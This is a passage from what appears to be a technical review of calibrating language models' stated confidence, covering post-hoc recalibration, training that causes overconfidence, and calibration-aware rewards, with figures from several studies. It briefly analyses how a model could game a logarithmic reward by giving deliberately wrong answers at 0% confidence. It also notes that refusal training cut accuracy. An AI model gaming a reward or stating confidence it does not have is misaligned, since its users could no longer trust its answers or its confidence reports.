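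### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence figures without changing the model. A researcher takes a set of answers marked right or wrong, compares the model's confidence with its accuracy, and fits a rule that converts confidence into expected accuracy. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it gave a confidence of 100, so the simplest correction would be to read its 100 as 79.

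Temperature scaling makes the correction with a single number, T. For a confidence of p,

corrected confidence = σ(log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ T)

where σ converts the result back to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses the T that best fits the marked answers. If T is above 1, every figure moves towards 50%. With T = 2, for example, 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes 55%. A related method, Platt scaling, also adds a constant, so it can move all the figures up or down.

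Isotonic regression fits a series of steps instead of a smooth curve. It sorts the answers by confidence and finds the steps that best match their accuracy without going down. Where accuracy falls as confidence rises, it merges the neighbouring groups into one step. This can correct errors of almost any shape, but each step needs many answers. If a step is based on 50 answers and the true accuracy is 75%, its estimate will typically be off by about 6 percentage points.

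### Why recalibration doesn't help find errors

AUROC depends only on how a model's confidence ranks its answers, so a correction that keeps the answers in the same order can't change it. Model A in the earlier scoring example got 75% of its answers right whether it gave them 90% or 70% confidence. Isotonic regression would change all its confidence scores to 75%, cutting its ECE from 0.11 to 0 but leaving its AUROC at 0.50.

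*A lightweight deep learning framework for reliable microscopy-based diagnosis of cutaneous leishmaniasis* shows the same thing with real data, though for an image model rather than a language model. The model estimated the probability that a microscope slide contained a skin parasite.

| Correction | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.983 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.156 | 0.983 |
| Platt scaling | 0.046 | 0.983 |
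| Isotonic regression | 0.023 | 0.978 |

Isotonic regression lowered the AUROC slightly, probably because merging groups creates ties. Temperature scaling made calibration worse. It can only move probabilities towards or away from 50%, which isn't always the right correction. With more than two options, it can also slightly change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, because each corrected probability then depends on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other options.

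A better calibration score doesn't guarantee better decisions. After Platt scaling, the parasite model classified every slide as infected, including the healthy ones. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* found a similar problem when language models predicted sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia outcomes. Their raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and recalibration greatly improved their Brier scores. But Platt scaling compressed the probabilities into a narrow range, which made them less useful than the raw ones for clinical decisions about gastric cancer and leukaemia.

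### Recalibration on biomedical text

De Oliveira, Garber and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on medical language for *A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness*. They gave nine models 13 sets of biomedical tasks, such as identifying relations between terms in a text. Many answers were partly right, so they used a version of ECE that gives partial credit.

Before correction, the average error was 42.0% for stated confidence and 27.3% for sample consistency. Combining the two gave 44.2%, higher than either alone. After isotonic regression or histogram binning, which replaces each confidence figure with the accuracy of its bin, the best average errors were between 0.1% and 4.1%.

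Those are excellent calibration scores, but they don't show that a doctor could use the corrected figures to find mistakes.

A correction may also fail on new data. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* applied temperature scaling to three models that grade eye disease from retinal photographs. On the original data, their ECE was between 0.014 and 0.022. On photographs from another collection, they were overconfident by roughly 5 to 15 points at most confidence levels. Language models may behave differently, but a hospital that recalibrates one on exam questions shouldn't assume the correction will hold for its own patients.

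### How training makes models overconfident

Recalibration adjusts a model's stated confidence without changing what made it overconfident, and training is probably part of the cause. Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Random guessing on a four-option question therefore scores a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudever attribute part of models' overconfidence to training and testing that reward them for always answering, an argument they take from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

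Developers often train reasoning models with the same all-or-nothing reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured its effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model. They trained the model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on six other sets of questions. Accuracy on those sets hardly changed (53.3% before and 53.9% after), but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 and AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores, since 46% of the answers were wrong. The reward didn't depend on stated confidence, so the training didn't penalize overconfidence.

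Human ratings may push models in the same direction. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave reward models the same reply with a high confidence score and with a low one. Every reward model it tested tended to score the high-confidence version higher, some more than others. It also found that assistants trained this way were overconfident on all five sets of questions. The experiment did not test the human raters themselves, but the assistant is trained on the reward models' scores.

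*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that training may reward confidence that regulates a model's style and caution without tying that confidence to correctness. Its experiments don't test this explanation.

Training can also leave a model underconfident. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, researchers trained a model to find clinical details in doctors' notes, using a method that discouraged overconfidence. Its F1 score, which combines missed details and false finds, rose from 0.819 to 0.986, but its average confidence stayed at 0.84. That confidence had been about right before training but was now nearly 15 points too low. Anyone who relies on a model's confidence would need to check it again after each round of training.

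### Training a model on its own record

If ordinary training gives a model no reason to state accurate confidence, developers can add examples that do. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1-70B. They built the training examples in four steps:

1. The model answers each question several times, and the researchers record its most common answer and how often it gave that answer.
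2. For each level of consistency, they calculate how often the common answer was right. If answers given eight times out of ten were right 60% of the time, the target confidence for such answers is 60%.
3. They add a little random noise to the targets.
4. They train the model to give its common answer together with the target confidence.

The trained model can then state its confidence after a single answer, without repeated sampling. The training used questions from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini on new questions from those three sets and on three sets not used in training.

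| Test questions | In training? | AUROC, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | No | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |

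The large falls in ECE are weaker evidence of improvement than the gains in AUROC. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.75 only if it gets at most a quarter of its answers right, so GPT-4.1-mini must have done very badly on the school mathematics, presumably because it had to answer without working through the problems. Learning to state low confidence on those problems would remove most of the calibration error. A general drop in confidence wouldn't produce the gains in AUROC, and greater skill doesn't explain them either, because accuracy barely changed.

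The gains on the medical questions were much smaller, but they grew when the researchers also trained the model to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right. With both kinds of training, AUROC on MetaMedQA reached 0.79 and ECE fell to 0.15. That AUROC is close to the 0.82 that the much stronger gpt-5.5 scored on the same benchmark without special training, although the prompts differed. An overall AUROC doesn't show whether the model got better at recognizing unanswerable questions, which are the main reason for using MetaMedQA.

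Training a model only to compare its confidence between questions didn't improve its numerical confidence ratings. Their AUROC on MetaMedQA was 0.69, slightly lower than before training. This suggests that the two tasks don't draw on a single underlying sense of certainty. If they did, training on one should have improved the other.

TruthfulQA is the closest of these tests to fact-checking, and training made calibration on it worse. GPT-4.1-mini was already fairly well calibrated on it, so learning to state lower confidence may have made the model underconfident. AUROC still rose, which suggests that the model's stated confidence became more informative but needed a different correction.

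In the same study, when the researchers skipped the second step, the conversion to observed accuracy, and used raw consistency as the target, AUROC stayed about the same, but ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40 instead of between 0.04 and 0.08. The model learned to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones by using its own consistency. The conversion was a form of recalibration and improved only the calibration. The noise affected neither score, but it stopped the model from defaulting to round numbers. On TriviaQA, the model used 81 different confidence values with noise and 12 without it.

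This result also matters for attempts to make models report their internal confidence faithfully, as *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) does with two 8-billion-parameter models. If a model's internal confidence is too high, the model will still be overconfident when it reports that confidence faithfully.

### What trained confidence tracks

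Yax and colleagues looked more closely at what models learn from such training. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, using MMLU-Pro, the Indian medical questions in MedMCQA, and arithmetic. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gives to the right option. They read the prediction from the model's internal state with a probe and tested it on topics left out of the training.

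Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this was measured with a probe instead of stated confidence. Part of the increase may come from that change of method.

But on new medical topics, the prediction followed the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, its correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Like repeated sampling, the prediction often failed when a model reliably picked the same wrong option, and was far too high on many such questions. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

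On arithmetic, the prediction correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (r = 0.99), probably because the test problems closely resembled the training problems. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine or general knowledge, the models' confidence followed consistency again. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more confidence reflected consistency rather than accuracy.

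Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can detect how consistent its own answers are on any subject, but it can learn that it tends to fail at a particular kind of question only from its results on similar questions, as an outside observer could. Because consistency is specific to each model, detecting it is closer to self-knowledge than the general sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found. But a model that consistently gives a false medical answer will probably remain confident in it unless the training covers closely related questions.

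These were small models that answered without reasoning, and after the training they could predict their accuracy but could no longer answer questions. A reasoning model might find some of its consistent errors while working through a problem.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of giving a model target figures to copy, developers can make its reward depend on the confidence it states. Damani and colleagues take the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence q. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a true chance p of being right,

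expected reward = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right.

For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, but 0.20 if it states 100%. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn at most 0.09 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn nothing.

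Without the point for a right answer, the best strategy would be to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, because it has no squared error. Even with that point, this strategy can score higher than an honest attempt if the penalty is logarithmic scoring, another standard way to reward honest probabilities, which penalises uncertainty much more heavily. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average with honest confidence, while the deliberately wrong answer would earn 0.

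Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the new reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with several paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the necessary facts. The table compares the trained model with the original model and with one trained on the usual reward. The figures for other subjects are averages over six sets of questions.

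| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other subjects (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, answer's token probability | 63.0 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Usual reward, separate confidence model | 63.0 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
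| Calibration reward | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Training with the calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and made stated confidence much more reliable. It also did better than training a second model only to judge the first one's answers, which takes about twice the computation. Token probability had a slightly higher AUROC on HotpotQA, so some information about which answers were correct was available without the new reward, but that advantage disappeared on other subjects.

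An ECE of 0.21 on other subjects is still poor. Damani and colleagues also found that the trained model could assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. None of the six other sets is a medical exam or a collection of claims to check, so the results don't show how much the reward would help in either field.

Changing the reward improved calibration more than having the model write about its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, asking the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 without this analysis and 0.03 with it.

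Training a model to be better calibrated in one subject may lower its accuracy in others. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues gave the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before applying the calibration reward. The resulting model had the best calibration of all the versions they tested on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the worked examples.

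Other researchers found similar benefits in even smaller models. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Rewarding only correct answers left Qwen 2.5 3B overconfident, while rewards that included the squared error left it well calibrated. The other two models mostly showed the same pattern. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

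### Do small models gain as much as large ones?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of training on three sizes of Qwen2.5. Calibration training teaches a model to match its confidence to its accuracy. ESMA, the paper's own method, aims to improve discrimination instead.

ESMA gives a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, a question about whether it knows the answer. A "yes" scores 2 points if the trivia answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a "no" scores 1 point either way. "Yes" therefore has the higher average score only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. ESMA makes many slightly altered copies of the model, scores each one, and shifts the model's parameters towards those of the higher-scoring copies.

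| Model size | ECE, before → after calibration training | AUROC, before | AUROC, calibration training | AUROC, ESMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.80 → 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 3 billion | 0.73 → 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 7 billion | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Calibration training nearly eliminated the measured expected calibration error (ECE) but raised AUROC by only 3 or 4 points. However, the ECEs from before training look too high. The smallest model got 43% of the questions right, and an overconfident model with that accuracy can't have an ECE above 0.57. The paper may have calculated ECE from a different set of answers, so it's uncertain how much ECE actually fell.

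With ESMA, all three models reached about the same AUROC, and the two smaller ones gained at least as much as the largest. This suggests that a small model can learn to judge its answers about as well as one several times its size. The smallest model still got only 42% of the trivia questions right, compared with 61% for the largest, so its users would have to discard or check many more answers. Steyvers and colleagues also found broadly similar gains in GPT-4.1-mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. None of these studies trained one of today's strongest models, which may have less to gain.

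Park and colleagues also tested whether ESMA only teaches a model which topics are easy. They taught the smallest model the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events, then trained it with ESMA on ordinary trivia. Its ability to tell which of the questions about invented events it could answer rose from 0.20 to 0.65 on a scale similar to d′, where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate. Nothing the model had read before could have shown which half it would learn, so this is fairly good evidence that it was drawing on its own knowledge.

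Learning to decline questions is a different skill from judging one's own knowledge. Park and colleagues also tried R-Tuning, which trains models to refuse questions beyond their knowledge. The method scored very well on its own measure of refusal, but the model's accuracy fell from 43% to 21%, and its yes-or-no judgements about its own knowledge became worse than chance.

### Other languages

Park and colleagues tested the same model, the smallest Qwen2.5 trained with ESMA in English only, on questions in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. The results give a first indication of how such training carries over to other languages.

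| Language | Discrimination, before → after | Accuracy after (%) | Judgements that matched the result, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.08 → 0.29 | 5.9 | 13.1 → 8.4 |
| Korean | 0.27 → 0.42 | 2.0 | 73.4 → 63.9 |
| Spanish | 0.49 → 0.63 | 8.2 | 23.9 → 38.8 |

Discrimination improved in all three languages but stayed well below the 0.93 that the model reached on English trivia. In Chinese it improved only slightly, and the model's judgements matched its results less often than before training. The trained model remained extremely overconfident in Chinese, getting about 6% of the questions right but wrongly claiming to know the answer to at least 85% of them. A fact-checking group working in Chinese would need to recalibrate the model on Chinese claims as well as train it, and its accuracy would still be far too low to rely on.

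None of these studies trained a model to give verdicts on claims and then measured its confidence across languages. Fact-checkers would need to run that test, with the same claims in every language, before using such training.
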